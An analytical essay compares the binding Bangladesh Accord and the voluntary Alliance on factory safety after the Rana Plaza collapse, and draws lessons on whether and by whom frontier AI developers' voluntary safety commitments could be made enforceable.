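# Binding and Voluntary Safety Agreements in the Garment Industry and Their Lessons for Frontier AI Commitments

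## The factory collapse, the two safety programmes and the AI pledges

The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh and the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety were factory-safety programmes that began in 2013, after the Rana Plaza building in Dhaka collapsed and killed more than a thousand people. Trade unions and labour-rights groups started the Accord and pressed clothing companies to sign it. It was a contract between the companies and the unions, which the unions could enforce through arbitration, a private hearing whose decision a court will uphold. A group of mainly North American companies founded the Alliance and governed it themselves. Over the same five years, both programmes inspected garment factories in Bangladesh, published their findings and pushed factory owners to make repairs.

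Since 2023, frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made a series of public safety promises. Nobody can take a developer to arbitration over these promises. The Bangladeshi programmes offer a fairly close look at what changes, and what stays the same, when an outside party can enforce a company's safety promise.

### Brands, suppliers and social audits

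In the garment trade, a brand is a clothing company or retailer that buys garments from factories it does not own, called its suppliers. According to *Fig Leaf for Fashion* (Kelly, Miedema and colleagues, 2019), a report for the Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of labour-rights groups, at least 29 international brands bought from the five factories in Rana Plaza. The report describes the tie between brands and suppliers as loose, because garment factories need little fixed machinery, so production moves easily between countries, and because placing one order does not commit a brand to placing another.

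In the 1990s, journalists and activists exposed child labour, forced overtime and physical abuse in factories that supplied well-known brands. Brands responded with codes of conduct, which set minimum standards for suppliers on hours, wages, health and safety. A social audit is a check on whether a supplier follows the code. An auditing firm typically sends a small team to the factory for a few days to inspect the site, read the records, and interview managers and workers. The team then reports to whoever commissioned the audit.

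The brand or the factory itself usually pays for the audit, which can bias the findings. Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022) draws on interviews with 20 current or former auditors, some of whom described clients asking them to delete findings, or to share serious ones orally and leave them out of the report. It also cites an academic analysis of 16,795 audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries, which found fewer violations where the supplier had paid than where the buyer had. This is only a correlation, and factories that pay for their own audits might conceivably be better run, but the auditors' accounts make lenient reporting the more likely explanation.

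Audits also miss problems that are hard to find in a short visit. In a survey of garment workers in Bangladesh by ELEVATE, a large auditing firm, 30% said they had witnessed or experienced sexual harassment. Over the same period, 0.18% of the firm's audits there found inhumane treatment of any kind. The first figure is a share of workers and the second a share of audits, but if 30% of workers had witnessed or experienced harassment, it must have occurred in far more than 0.18% of factories.

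Even after a good audit, the auditing firm can only suggest corrections to its client. The factory and the brands that buy from it decide whether to make them. Because the reports stay private, workers and rival buyers cannot know what the auditors found.

### The audits at Rana Plaza

Rana Plaza had eight storeys, and its owners had built the upper ones in breach of the original design and building regulations. Large cracks appeared on 23 April 2013. A bank and shops on the lower floors closed the next day, but several thousand garment workers went in because, according to Donaghey and Reinecke's *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility* (2017), they lacked a collective voice with which to refuse. The building collapsed that day. Kelly and colleagues put the death toll at no fewer than 1,134, Clean Clothes Campaign's *The Accord on Safety* gives 1,138, and the Accord's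 own published history gives only "more than 1,000".

Auditors had inspected at least two of the five factories. In June 2012 the Indian arm of TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, audited Phantom Apparel against the code of the Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI), a European business association. A BSCI member ordered the audit, which took three person-days on site and half a day elsewhere. The report said the building was of "good construction quality" and had the necessary legal approvals. Builders were adding the illegal floors at the time, according to Kelly and colleagues. The auditors also missed child labour, which it was their job to check for.

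TÜV said after the disaster that it had followed BSCI's tools and procedures and that its system did not cover fire and building safety, as Human Rights Watch's *Germany Paved the Way for Revamping Social Audits* (2018) reports. This defence has some merit, because a few days of social auditing could not have established whether the columns could carry more floors. But the 2009 BSCI standard obliged factories to provide a safe and healthy workplace and required auditors to be competent in industrial safety. ECCHR, a legal human-rights organisation that brought complaints over the audit, also asks in *More for show than safety* why TÜV's report called the structure good if assessing it was outside TÜV's task. A buyer could not easily tell that assessment from an engineer's finding.

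The second factory was New Wave, which the auditing firm Bureau Veritas had visited for the Canadian retailer Loblaws. Bangladeshi garment workers brought a class action against both companies, and a court dismissed it on procedural grounds in 2017. In Germany, survivors and rights groups took TÜV to the government office that hears complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. After two years the office had brought about no settlement, but it published a list of concerns about the auditing business, including auditors' technical expertise and the way clients pay for audits.

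The auditor's duty was to its client, and the brand had written its code of conduct for suppliers and, in effect, for shoppers. Neither had promised the workers on the upper floors anything they could enforce.

### The Accord and the Alliance

Unions and labour-rights groups had been trying to change this before the collapse. In 2012 they drew up a memorandum on factory safety in Bangladesh that would take effect once four companies had signed, but they could not find enough signatories. After Rana Plaza they reworked it into the Accord, which 40 brands signed initially. By July 2015 there were 220, according to International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, the programme's own history. The brands signed with eight Bangladeshi unions and two global union federations, IndustriALL for garment workers and UNI for shop workers.

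Under the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), each brand agreed to make its suppliers accept inspections under an independent safety inspector and complete, on a mandatory timetable, the repairs that the inspector ordered. If a supplier refused, the brand had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it. Brands would fund the programme in proportion to their production in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each. They also agreed to keep orders from their main suppliers at or above roughly the previous year's level for the first two years, so that factory owners could pay for repairs with some confidence that they would still have orders afterwards.

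Some large American companies, notably Gap and Walmart, would not sign a contract of this kind and launched the Alliance on 10 July 2013. Donaghey and Reinecke interviewed 69 people across both programmes, and respondents described the Alliance as a "me too" initiative. Like the Accord, it had common safety standards, specialist inspections, training and published progress reports. Members promised to have every factory they used inspected within a year. They paid fees that rose with their imports from Bangladesh, up to $1 million a year, twice the Accord's ceiling. Unions were not parties to the Alliance, though a few union representatives later sat on a committee that could advise its board.

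The table draws mostly on Donaghey and Reinecke's figures for October 2016. The data on the Alliance's initial membership come from Clean Clothes Campaign's *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh and the Gap/Walmart scheme*, a partisan comparison from July 2013.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | May 2013 | July 2013 |
| Parties | Brands, two global union federations, eight Bangladeshi unions | Brands only |
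| Length | Five years | Five years, with a minimum of two for each member |
| Brands | 40 at first, over 200 by October 2016 | 17 at first, 29 by October 2016 |
| Factories, October 2016 | 1,646 | 770, about half of them also in the Accord |
| What was "legally binding" | The brands' duties on inspection, repairs, orders and funding, through arbitration | Payment of fees, including fees for leaving |

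Because some factories supplied brands in both programmes, the two had to agree on common engineering standards, which they based on Bangladesh's national building code, and they accepted each other's inspections of those shared factories. Inspectors from both programmes therefore looked for much the same faults. The programmes differed mainly in who governed them and who could enforce them.

The Alliance closed in 2018. Brands and unions have renewed the Accord several times, and since 2020 a Bangladeshi body, the RMG Sustainability Council, has run the Accord's inspections. The current version took effect in November 2023 for three years and renews automatically for three more. By September 2026, the International Accord counted 300 brands as signatories.

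### What AI developers have promised

The first AI pledges were voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which the Biden administration announced on 21 July 2023, and eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies promised the administration and the public that they would have people inside and outside the firm attack their models to find dangerous abilities, giving priority to biological weapons and hacking. They also promised to guard the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), share safety lessons with one another, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, and develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images. Ee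 and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out that the companies never stated how test results would affect the decision to release a model. Some of the promises involved outside oversight, but Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023) noted that nobody had specified who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

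The second round, in May 2024, partly filled that gap. Sixteen organisations from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and others joined later. Each undertook to assess its models for severe risks, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how it would keep below them. If it could not keep below them, it would not develop or deploy the model. On paper, this promise is stronger than any in the White House text. The signatories also agreed to be open about how they carried out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit, and to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in checking. The two host governments announced the commitments, but neither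 they nor anyone else signed as a party with rights of its own.

The Seoul signatories each promised to publish a frontier safety framework by the next AI summit, in France in February 2025. A framework is the developer's own policy on which capabilities it regards as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. The company should give its thresholds, its reasons for choosing them, examples of situations it would find intolerable, and the steps it will take to reduce the risk. It may revise its approach as the science develops, provided that it publishes the change and the reasons. A framework is thus a promise to anyone who reads it, on terms that the company sets and can change. A growing body of law now covers some of the same ground.

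### From voluntary to binding

A binding agreement is a promise to another party who can have an arbitrator or a court enforce it. A voluntary pledge is a public promise that its maker can change or break without legal consequence. The people a pledge is meant to benefit may have little legal basis for enforcing it. In 2007, for example, a labour-rights group sued Walmart in California on behalf of workers over breaches of the overtime rules in its supplier code. According to Donaghey and Reinecke, Walmart told the courts that it had written the code to protect itself from reputational harm and that the workers therefore had no standing to sue.

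Many promises fall between binding and voluntary, and the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety is the best example. Its organisers stressed that it was legally binding, and its financial terms were. Under its *Members Agreement*, a company that left within two years owed the full five years' fees, less what it had already paid. For companies in the top fee band, the five years' fees totalled $5 million. A company that left later owed one further year's fee. In a July 2013 table, the campaigners claimed that members could leave for a portion of their "modest administrative fees", which understates the penalty for leaving early.

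A member of the Alliance could face serious legal trouble for missing a payment, but not for continuing to buy from a dangerous building. Members agreed not to buy from any factory that "the Member has deemed to be unsafe", so each company judged for itself whether its duty had arisen. Each would also decide for itself how to deal with factories that inspectors had rated as at risk. Workers and unions could not enforce the agreement because it created no rights for third parties, and the members waived all claims against one another. This left the Alliance's own bylaws as the only means of enforcement.

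The Accord is much closer to the binding end, though some of its clauses are weaker than its reputation suggests. Any dispute under the agreement could go to arbitration, including one over a brand's failure to make a supplier carry out repairs. But brands had to maintain orders only where the business was "commercially viable" for them, and they owed only "reasonable efforts" to find new jobs for workers whose factory lost its orders. An arbitrator can enforce such terms, but has much less guidance in deciding whether a brand has broken them. It therefore makes more sense to judge how binding each clause is than to judge a document as a whole.

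On that test, the AI pledges are more voluntary than the Alliance was, since a developer can abandon them without owing even a fee. A Seoul signatory pledges to go ahead with a risky model only if it assesses that the remaining risk is below its threshold. The company sets that threshold, ideally with outside input, and decides whether its own model has crossed it, much as an Alliance member decided whether its own supplier was unsafe.

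It is too quick to conclude that AI developers should sign something like the Accord, because the binding contract was only one of several things that set the Accord apart from ordinary social auditing. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* lists six components, including independent inspection, public disclosure of every report, and a commitment by brands to ensure that repairs were funded. The Alliance had versions of some of these without the contract, though Donaghey and Reinecke think the Accord embarrassed it into adopting several of them. Worker Rights Consortium's *Questions and Answers on the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety* (2019) insists that a safety programme must be a binding agreement in which workers' representatives have legal power to enforce and a real share in decisions. That view is to be expected from the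 Consortium, which helped to design the Accord and signed it as a witness.

Which parts of the Accord made it effective, and would they work for AI developers? The second question is difficult because an AI developer would be promising to restrain itself. The brands promised to police buildings that other people owned, and they could take their orders elsewhere if an owner refused to make repairs.

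## Who signs, who governs and who can leave

### Negotiating the Accord

Unions started work on what became the Accord three years before Rana Plaza. In February 2010 a fire at the Garib & Garib sweater factory in Dhaka killed 21 workers, and an international union federation that later merged into IndustriALL drew up safety proposals with Bangladeshi unions. Gap, Walmart, H&M and other large buyers met the unions in Dhaka to discuss safety. Clean Clothes Campaign and Maquila Solidarity Network, two labour-rights groups that took part in the talks, report in *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013) that a second meeting that December produced few if any concrete proposals. Less than two weeks later another factory fire killed 29 people.

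In April 2011 the parties set up a committee to draft a memorandum on factory safety, but neither the brands nor the Bangladesh Garment Manufacturers and Exporters Association (BGMEA), which represents factory owners, followed through. The unions and labour-rights groups then negotiated with brands separately. Gap talked to them for most of 2011 and contributed to the text, but refused to sign, and in October 2012 announced its own programme. PVH, the American owner of Tommy Hilfiger and Calvin Klein, signed in March 2012, and the German retailer Tchibo signed that September.

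The memorandum would take effect only once four major buyers had signed. This rule made some sense, because a brand that paid for safer factories on its own would have higher costs than its rivals. But only two brands signed, so the agreement had no effect. No others joined, even after a fire at the Tazreen factory killed at least 112 workers in November 2012. Walmart, Tesco, Carrefour and Migros instead proposed a looser programme, with no binding way to settle disputes and no commitment on prices or orders.

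Rana Plaza collapsed five days before brands and unions were due to discuss both plans in Geneva on 29 April 2013. A committee tried to merge the plans, but the two sides could not agree on the principles. On 5 May, IndustriALL, UNI and their allies published their own text and gave brands ten days to endorse it. H&M, the largest buyer of Bangladeshi clothing, agreed on 13 May, and almost 40 companies followed within days.

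The obvious explanation for the rush to sign is public anger after the collapse, not better drafting, since the new text was close to the one brands had been turning down for eight months. H&M's decision probably also reassured smaller brands that they would not be alone. It helped that the unions had a complete agreement ready while the pressure lasted.

The unions gave up the memorandum's requirement that a brand dropping an unsafe factory move its orders to another factory in Bangladesh if possible. In return, they got a five-year programme instead of a two-year one. The labour-rights groups gave up their place as full parties. They had signed the memorandum and had a role in governing it, but they signed the Accord only as witnesses, which made the Accord a collective agreement between companies and unions.

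### Seats and votes

Article 4 of the Accord put a steering committee in charge of the programme. The unions and the brands each chose up to three members, and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, chose a neutral chair. Although the brands paid for the programme, they could not outvote the unions on their own. Donaghey and Reinecke found that equal seats made the committee more argumentative. Union members, backed by the threat of arbitration, used the committee to raise subjects that the brands found uncomfortable, such as how much the brands should contribute to repairs and workers' lost wages.

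The Alliance's board had four brand representatives, three outside experts, an independent chair and, until July 2015, the president of BGMEA. Unions had no seat. The Alliance later added a labour committee, which could advise the board but had no vote. IndustriALL and the International Trade Union Confederation made clear that they expected their member unions to decline invitations to join it. Some Marxist-Leninist unions from the rival World Federation of Trade Unions accepted, which gave the Alliance some of its legitimacy, even though the programme was led by Walmart, which Donaghey and Reinecke call "determinedly anti-union".

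Donaghey and Reinecke use the labour committee as an example of what they call "levelling up". They conducted 69 interviews between October 2013 and late 2015, 29 in the countries where brands are based and 40 in Bangladesh, where they made three two-week trips and visited four factories, two from each programme. Interviewees included union officials, factory owners, and staff of the brands, the ILO and both programmes. They concluded that the Accord had set a high standard on worker representation, inspections and openness, and that Alliance members had to match some of it if they wanted their own programme to be credible. Nine months in, for instance, the Alliance amended its bylaws to protect workers from reprisals, at its labour committee's request. The Accord also came under pressure. Critics in Bangladesh complained that it excluded employers, and its steering committee began to meet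 BGMEA twice a year.

These interviews cannot show what the Alliance would have done if the Accord had never existed. Some of the convergence came about because the programmes needed common engineering standards for the factories they shared. But sharing factories does not explain the Alliance's labour committee. The Alliance's brands had left unions out, and they probably set up the committee out of embarrassment.

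The Alliance did not copy the Accord's union votes, its arbitration clause or its commitment to keep placing orders. Competition seems to have improved the parts of the programme that outsiders could easily see and compare, but it seems to have had much less effect on the parts that would have given others power over the members.

### Which importers joined

Most companies that bought clothes from Bangladesh joined neither programme. In *Firm participation in voluntary regulatory initiatives*, Ahlquist and Mosley (2021) used US customs records of nearly 100,000 shipments from Bangladesh to identify 1,356 companies that had received them. The records covered parts of 2011 and 2012 and the period from March 2013 to August 2015. Of these companies, 24 had signed the Accord or belonged to a signatory, and 29 had the same connection to the Alliance. One company, Fruit of the Loom, was in both.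 Fewer than 4% of the importers had joined either programme.

Ahlquist and Mosley then estimated how a company's characteristics affected its chance of joining, holding the others constant:

| Characteristic | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters in the US | 85% less likely to join | No clear difference |
| Publicly traded, or owned by a company that is | About 3 times as likely | About 15 times as likely |
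| Large importer (75th percentile) compared with a small one (25th) | About twice as likely | More than 3 times as likely |

Retailers and companies with consumer brands were also more likely to join both, although so few companies joined that the exact multiples are very uncertain. The pattern makes sense because a company has more to gain from joining if shoppers know its name, if its shareholders worry about scandals, or if it buys so much from Bangladesh that another disaster there would hurt it. An unknown private wholesaler can let others pay for safer factories and still benefit if the country's reputation improves.

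Accord signatories received 4% of the shipments by weight, and Alliance members received 13%. The Alliance figure is hard to reconcile with Donaghey and Reinecke, who report that its North American members accounted for 90% of Bangladesh's garment exports to the US. Ahlquist and Mosley treat their shares as lower bounds because some importers disguise their names in customs filings, and they think their data cover only 40 to 50% of the trade by value. But even if Alliance members had received every shipment missing from the data, their share would be roughly 60%. To reach 90%, they would also have had to receive a great many of the recorded shipments under other names, which seems unlikely.

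The programmes probably protected more workers than these shares suggest. A factory that made shirts for one Accord brand and nine other buyers still had to let the inspectors in, so the workers filling orders for all ten buyers had a safer building.

### The factory owners' objection

No factory owner signed the Accord or sat on its steering committee, although the owners had to make the repairs and were expected to pay much of the cost. Many resented this. In interviews, managers compared the Accord to a guest who tells the host to change the house. The government sided with the owners, partly because garments made up about 80% of the country's exports.

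The Accord's defenders could reply that its purpose was to make owners do things they had failed to do, and that giving them seats would have let them obstruct it. BGMEA had already had a chance to help write the memorandum in 2011. The Alliance's experience also suggests that giving owners a seat does little to prevent conflict. Local employers and officials regarded the Alliance as more legitimate because it included BGMEA, but the association's president resigned from the Alliance's board in July 2015 over differences with the programme.

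This is a good reply as long as the brands have enough buying power to overrule the owners, but it is a weaker plan for staying in the country, because the owners had political influence and could go to court.

### The court case and the handover

The lawsuit that pushed the Accord out of Bangladesh began with a factory owner who had failed the Alliance's requirements. Because each programme recognised the other's decisions, the owner lost access to Accord brands as well. The owner made some repairs and asked the Accord for approval. The Accord refused, but the national inspection programme, whose standards were less strict, gave its approval. The owner then sued, arguing that the national programme's approval should be enough for the Accord too. The judges, on their own initiative, examined whether the Accord could legally operate at all.

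Ahlquist and Mosley report that in May 2018 the High Court ordered the Accord to stop work by that November. The Supreme Court suspended the order. In 2019 the Supreme Court accepted that the 2013 emergency had justified the Accord in doing some of the state's work, but held that the emergency was over. It gave the Accord 281 days to end its operations. The brands, the unions and BGMEA then negotiated a successor, the RMG Sustainability Council (RSC), which took over in June 2020.

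Factory owners now had the seats that the Accord had denied them. BGMEA's representatives, brands and unions each held a third of the RSC's board, according to Eastern Eye's *Retailers unions agree to extend Bangladesh workers safety accord by 3 months*. Unions had previously held half of the members' seats. In 2021 they and their allies warned that the RSC would not impose the same binding duties on individual brands as the Accord had, FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord extended by three months* reports. Babul Akter, a Bangladeshi union leader, said that no factory was safe without a legally binding agreement. Rubana Huq of BGMEA wanted a deal that every brand would sign.

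The solution was to separate the contract from the inspections. In August 2021 the brands and the two global union federations agreed on the International Accord, which is run by a foundation in the Netherlands. The brands promised in the agreement to support the work of the RSC, which carries out the inspections. For example, after a gas explosion and fire killed at least nine people at a factory in Ashulia in September 2026, RSC engineers made the first observations at the site, according to the International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* (2026).

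This arrangement keeps the brands' promises enforceable while giving the owners a say in how the programme runs, which matters in practice. Signatories of the International Accord agreed to let workers complain about wages and other matters besides safety from November 2025, but by February 2026 the expansion was on hold, to follow a slower plan approved by the RSC's board. The International Accord cites readiness and avoiding duplication as the reasons. Whatever the reasons, brands and unions can no longer change the programme in Bangladesh by agreeing between themselves.

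The Alliance closed on 31 December 2018 and handed its helpline and training to local organisations. In March 2019 several former members and some other brands set up Nirapon, a locally managed body, to take on part of the Alliance's monitoring and training. Ahlquist and Mosley doubted at the time whether Nirapon would attract enough brands or money.

### Leaving by not signing again

A brand could not simply leave the Accord mid-term, but it was bound for the next term only if it signed the new agreement. The number of signatories fell at each of the first two renewals and then recovered.

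| Date | Agreement | Brands |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | 2013 Accord | Over 200 |
| January 2018 | 2018 Transition Accord | 60 |
| March 2019 | 2018 Transition Accord | 192 |
| Late 2021 | 2021 International Accord | 91 |
| 2022 | 2021 International Accord | Over 170 |
| September 2026 | 2023 International Accord | 300 |

The low figures show that the unions had to recruit most of the membership again every few years. Because the figures come from the months when brands were still deciding whether to sign, they aren't evidence that most members quit in 2018. In 2022 IndustriALL complained that most North American brands still hadn't joined.

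The 300 brands are based in 26 countries and buy about $26 billion of goods a year from Bangladesh and Pakistan, according to International Accord. The number of brands is a record, but not all of them have made promises about Bangladesh. Signatories have to join only one of the two country programmes, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Brands commit to new six year safety programme*. The Bangladesh agreement had 201 signatories in August 2024.

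When the Pakistan Accord came up for renewal at the start of 2026, more than 100 brands signed again. Four, including Hugo Boss and LPP, indicated that they would not. IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord* calls this "completely unacceptable", but a union cannot take a company to arbitration for declining to sign a new contract.

The 2023 agreement provided for automatic renewal after three years, which Just Style's *New framework agreement agreed by International Accord signatories* reported would remove the need for future negotiations. But in April 2026 International Accord announced that brands and unions were preparing to negotiate a renewal of the Bangladesh agreement beyond 31 December 2026. IndustriALL's *Thirteen years on*, from the same month, reported that the unions wanted wider coverage, a broader complaints system and a governance structure that "works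 effectively". IndustriALL's general secretary, Atle Høie, worried that brands might use the talks to weaken the agreement. Automatic renewal can keep a contract in force if nobody acts, but it does not stop either side from reopening the terms.

### Who sits opposite the AI developers

The AI pledges have no equivalent of the unions, though several existing bodies do part of the job.

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing in AI to the Alliance. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members fund and govern it, and use it to develop common safety practices and share information about threats. This work is useful, and competitors may well speak more freely when no campaigners are present. But unlike the Alliance, which inspected its members' suppliers, the Forum does not inspect its members' models. There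 is also no rival binding agreement to put pressure on it to do more.

Some developers have tried to build a check into the company itself. Anthropic set up a trust in 2023 whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose some of its directors, eventually a majority. This gives the trustees much more power than the Alliance gave its labour committee. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent, and members of the public have no contract that lets them demand that the trustees act.

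In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. The board had accused Altman of a lack of candour without citing a specific safety breach, so the episode did not directly test whether a board can enforce a safety promise. But it suggests that directors will struggle to overrule a chief executive whom the staff and investors support. The garment unions were in a stronger position in this respect, since a brand's employees and shareholders could not vote them off the steering committee.

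Governments have the most power of any of these candidates, and they can pass laws instead of asking for promises. They are weaker as recipients of voluntary pledges. The Biden administration, which collected the first set, left office in January 2025, and its successor inherited no right to enforce them. Governments also want their own AI companies to succeed. Bangladesh, which depends on garment exports, is an extreme case of this conflict of interest, but a country that hopes to lead the world in AI will have similar reasons to be lenient with its developers.

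The developers' own employees are the most obvious candidates to take the unions' role in an AI agreement, since they are often the first to know when something is wrong. But many own shares in the company, and most of the people a dangerous model might harm don't work there. Existing unions have the right legal form and experience of bargaining over AI. Hollywood's writers and actors won contract terms on it in 2023, though from studios that use AI, not companies that develop it. But union members are mainly concerned with their work, and it isn't obvious that a screenwriters' union should decide whether a model's knowledge of biology makes it too dangerous to release.

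A coalition of safety and consumer organisations looks better placed to hold the contract. It is fair to object that nobody elected these organisations to represent humanity, but the garment unions were not very representative either. At the time of the disaster, only 65 of about 1,500 Accord factories had a registered union. PVH and Tchibo had also been willing to sign the 2012 memorandum with labour-rights groups as full parties. Above all, the coalition would need funding that does not depend on the developers' discretion and is enough to pay lawyers and technical staff for years.

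The developers would have to take part too. A frontier AI developer acts as both brand and factory, so no separate buyer can sign on its behalf and force it to comply. The companies that supply its computing power come closest to filling that role, but some of the largest, such as Google and Microsoft, are developers themselves.

It would be difficult to get leading AI developers to sign. Most are American, and American importers were especially reluctant to join the Accord. But there are far fewer frontier AI companies than there were buyers of Bangladeshi garments, so a few signatures would cover much of the industry. A single large developer might be enough to start with, if the agreement took effect without waiting for three others. The remaining developers would then be compared with the signatory, as the Alliance was compared with the Accord. If they responded as the Alliance did, they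 would probably start publishing similar reports well before they gave anyone else a vote.

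## How unions could take a brand to arbitration

Article 5 of the Accord set out how unions could take a brand to arbitration after a dispute in the steering committee. Without this step, a brand could have lost an argument there and carried on as before, and the unions' seats on the committee would have been worth much less.

### Petition, vote, appeal and award

Under the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh*, a union with a complaint against a brand first filed a petition with the steering committee, which had at most 21 days to decide it by majority vote. Either side could then appeal to "a final and binding arbitration process". If the brand lost and did not comply, the union could ask a court in the brand's home country to enforce the award.

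This last step relied on the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty under which most countries have agreed that their courts will enforce arbitration awards made abroad. A court can refuse only on narrow grounds, for example if the losing side had no chance to present its case. The treaty mattered because the brands kept most of their money in Europe and North America, so a union that won in a Bangladeshi court might have struggled to collect. Bangladeshi courts were also a poor place to bring a case. *The Bangladesh Accord* (Dunning, 2018), a lecture by a barrister who sat as an arbitrator in both of the Accord's cases, quotes an assessment that the country's judiciary was not independent and enforced contracts inefficiently.

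Only signatories could use article 5. A worker who found a fire exit locked could complain to the Accord's inspectors, but she needed a union to bring a case against the brand she sewed for. Brands could also file against each other, and the Accord's executive director or chief safety inspector could start a complaint.

Unions and brands had written the arbitration clause in a hurry. Two days after the first signatures, the law professor Alford (2013), in *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)*, pointed out that it named no governing law, no proper set of arbitration rules and no seat. The seat is the legal home of an arbitration, whose courts can step in if one side refuses to take part. Without one, a union facing an uncooperative brand would not have known which court to ask. Alford also noted that the New York Convention seemed to cover only the arbitrators' award, so a union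 that won in the steering committee might still have had to arbitrate to get a decision a court would enforce. Alford guessed that the parties would "muddle through".

### Why Walmart's code gave workers no claim

Workers who made goods for Walmart's suppliers in Bangladesh, China and several other countries sued Walmart in California over its supplier code, but they had nothing like article 5 to rely on. Walmart had written the code into its supply contracts, along with a statement that it could inspect the factories. The workers argued that by doing so Walmart had promised to monitor their employers, and that the promise was for their benefit.

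A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2009, in *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores*. It held that Walmart had reserved a right to inspect its suppliers but had not taken on a duty to do so. The suppliers had made the code's promises about wages and hours to Walmart, which could have enforced them against a supplier, but the workers had no right to enforce them against Walmart.

Article 12 of the Accord closed this gap. It stated that a brand "shall require" its suppliers to make the repairs the inspectors ordered, and the brand owed this duty to the unions. An AI developer's safety framework is closer to Walmart's code than to article 12.

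The enforceable duties in the Alliance's contract were mostly about fees, and Dunning found no dispute resolution or arbitration mechanism in it. Dunning attributes the American companies' refusal to join the Accord to the legal climate at home, where investors readily fund class actions. The companies feared being held liable both for breaking the Accord's terms and for deaths and injuries in their suppliers' factories.

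This fear was reasonable. Article 5 covered only disputes between the parties that arose under the agreement, which Alford read as excluding claims over injuries to third parties. But injured workers could have sued in an ordinary American court without relying on article 5, and pointed to the Accord as evidence that the brand had accepted responsibility for its suppliers' buildings. The Walmart plaintiffs lacked that kind of evidence. Still, the fear did not stop PVH, an American company, from signing.

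### The two cases in The Hague

In 2016 IndustriALL and UNI, the two global union federations, took two brands to arbitration with nearly identical complaints. Each inspected factory had a corrective action plan, which listed the repairs it had to make and their deadlines. The unions alleged that the brands had not made their suppliers meet these deadlines. They also alleged that the brands had not agreed terms that made the repairs affordable, as article 22 required.

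The steering committee had already considered both complaints, appointing one brand representative and one union representative to investigate each. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017), both investigators in the second case accepted that the brand had no systematic way of managing its duties under the Accord until early 2016. But the committee's three brand members found that the complaint had no merit, and its three union members found that it did. The first complaint also failed to get a majority. *A Model for Business and Human Rights through International Arbitration* (Desierto, 2017) recounts that the neutral chair from the ILO repeatedly declined to vote.

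The unions filed for arbitration against the first brand on 8 July 2016 and against the second on 11 October. In the first case, they asked the arbitrators to declare that the brand had broken the Accord and to order it to put the cost of repairs into escrow, an account that a third party controls. They also asked for hazard pay for the workers, which the Accord does not mention. They sought similar orders against the second brand.

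Both brands denied the claims. They also said that article 5 had serious defects that might make it unworkable, much as Alford had warned. But they agreed, for these disputes only, to arbitrate under the United Nations' standard rules for commercial cases. This concession may have spared the unions months of looking for a court that could compel the brands to arbitrate.

The Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA), an intergovernmental body in The Hague, administered the cases. It does not decide disputes itself. The unions chose one arbitrator and the brands chose Dunning. The two sides could not agree on a third, so the PCA's secretary-general appointed one in February 2017, 210 days after the first filing.

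Article 5 lacked a sentence naming the governing law, and this soon caused delay. The unions wanted to exchange the first written arguments on 3 April. The brands asked for 12 May, partly because they had to consult lawyers in Bangladesh and the Netherlands about the applicable law, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 1* (2017). The arbitrators chose 24 April.

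### The ruling on tied votes

The brands mainly objected that the unions had come to arbitration too early. Article 5 allowed an appeal from a "decision" of the steering committee, which was supposed to decide by majority vote. The brands argued that a tie was not a decision, so there was nothing to appeal.

On 4 September 2017 the arbitrators unanimously rejected the brands' reading. They found that article 5 did not require a decision to take any particular form, and that a 21-day limit left no room for long written judgments. They also pointed out that, under the brands' reading, a union could take a tied complaint to arbitration only if a union representative voted against it, so that it lost by a majority and the union could appeal. In a passage that Desierto quotes, they concluded that the signatories could not have intended "that kind of gamesmanship".

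This ruling is probably the most important result of the two cases. If the brands had won, three brand votes and a chair who stayed silent could have blocked any complaint. The unions would have had equal seats on the committee but, in practice, no way to enforce the contract without the brands' consent. The arbitrators also expected to examine the facts and the law for themselves, which resolved another of Alford's doubts, that they might be limited to reviewing the committee's errors.

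### Why nobody can name the brands

The arbitrators initially ordered the parties to keep even the existence of the cases secret. The brands wanted broad secrecy to continue, but the arbitrators refused because the Accord covered more than 1,600 factories and over two million workers, and the public had an interest in how it worked. But they also noted that the Accord published information about factories while keeping secret which brands bought from them. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Issues Decision on Admissibility of Claims and Confidentiality* (2017), the arbitrators compromised by releasing basic information and edited documents while withholding the brands' names.

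The names remain secret. Under the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Termination Order* (2018), the confidentiality arrangements continue after the end of the case.

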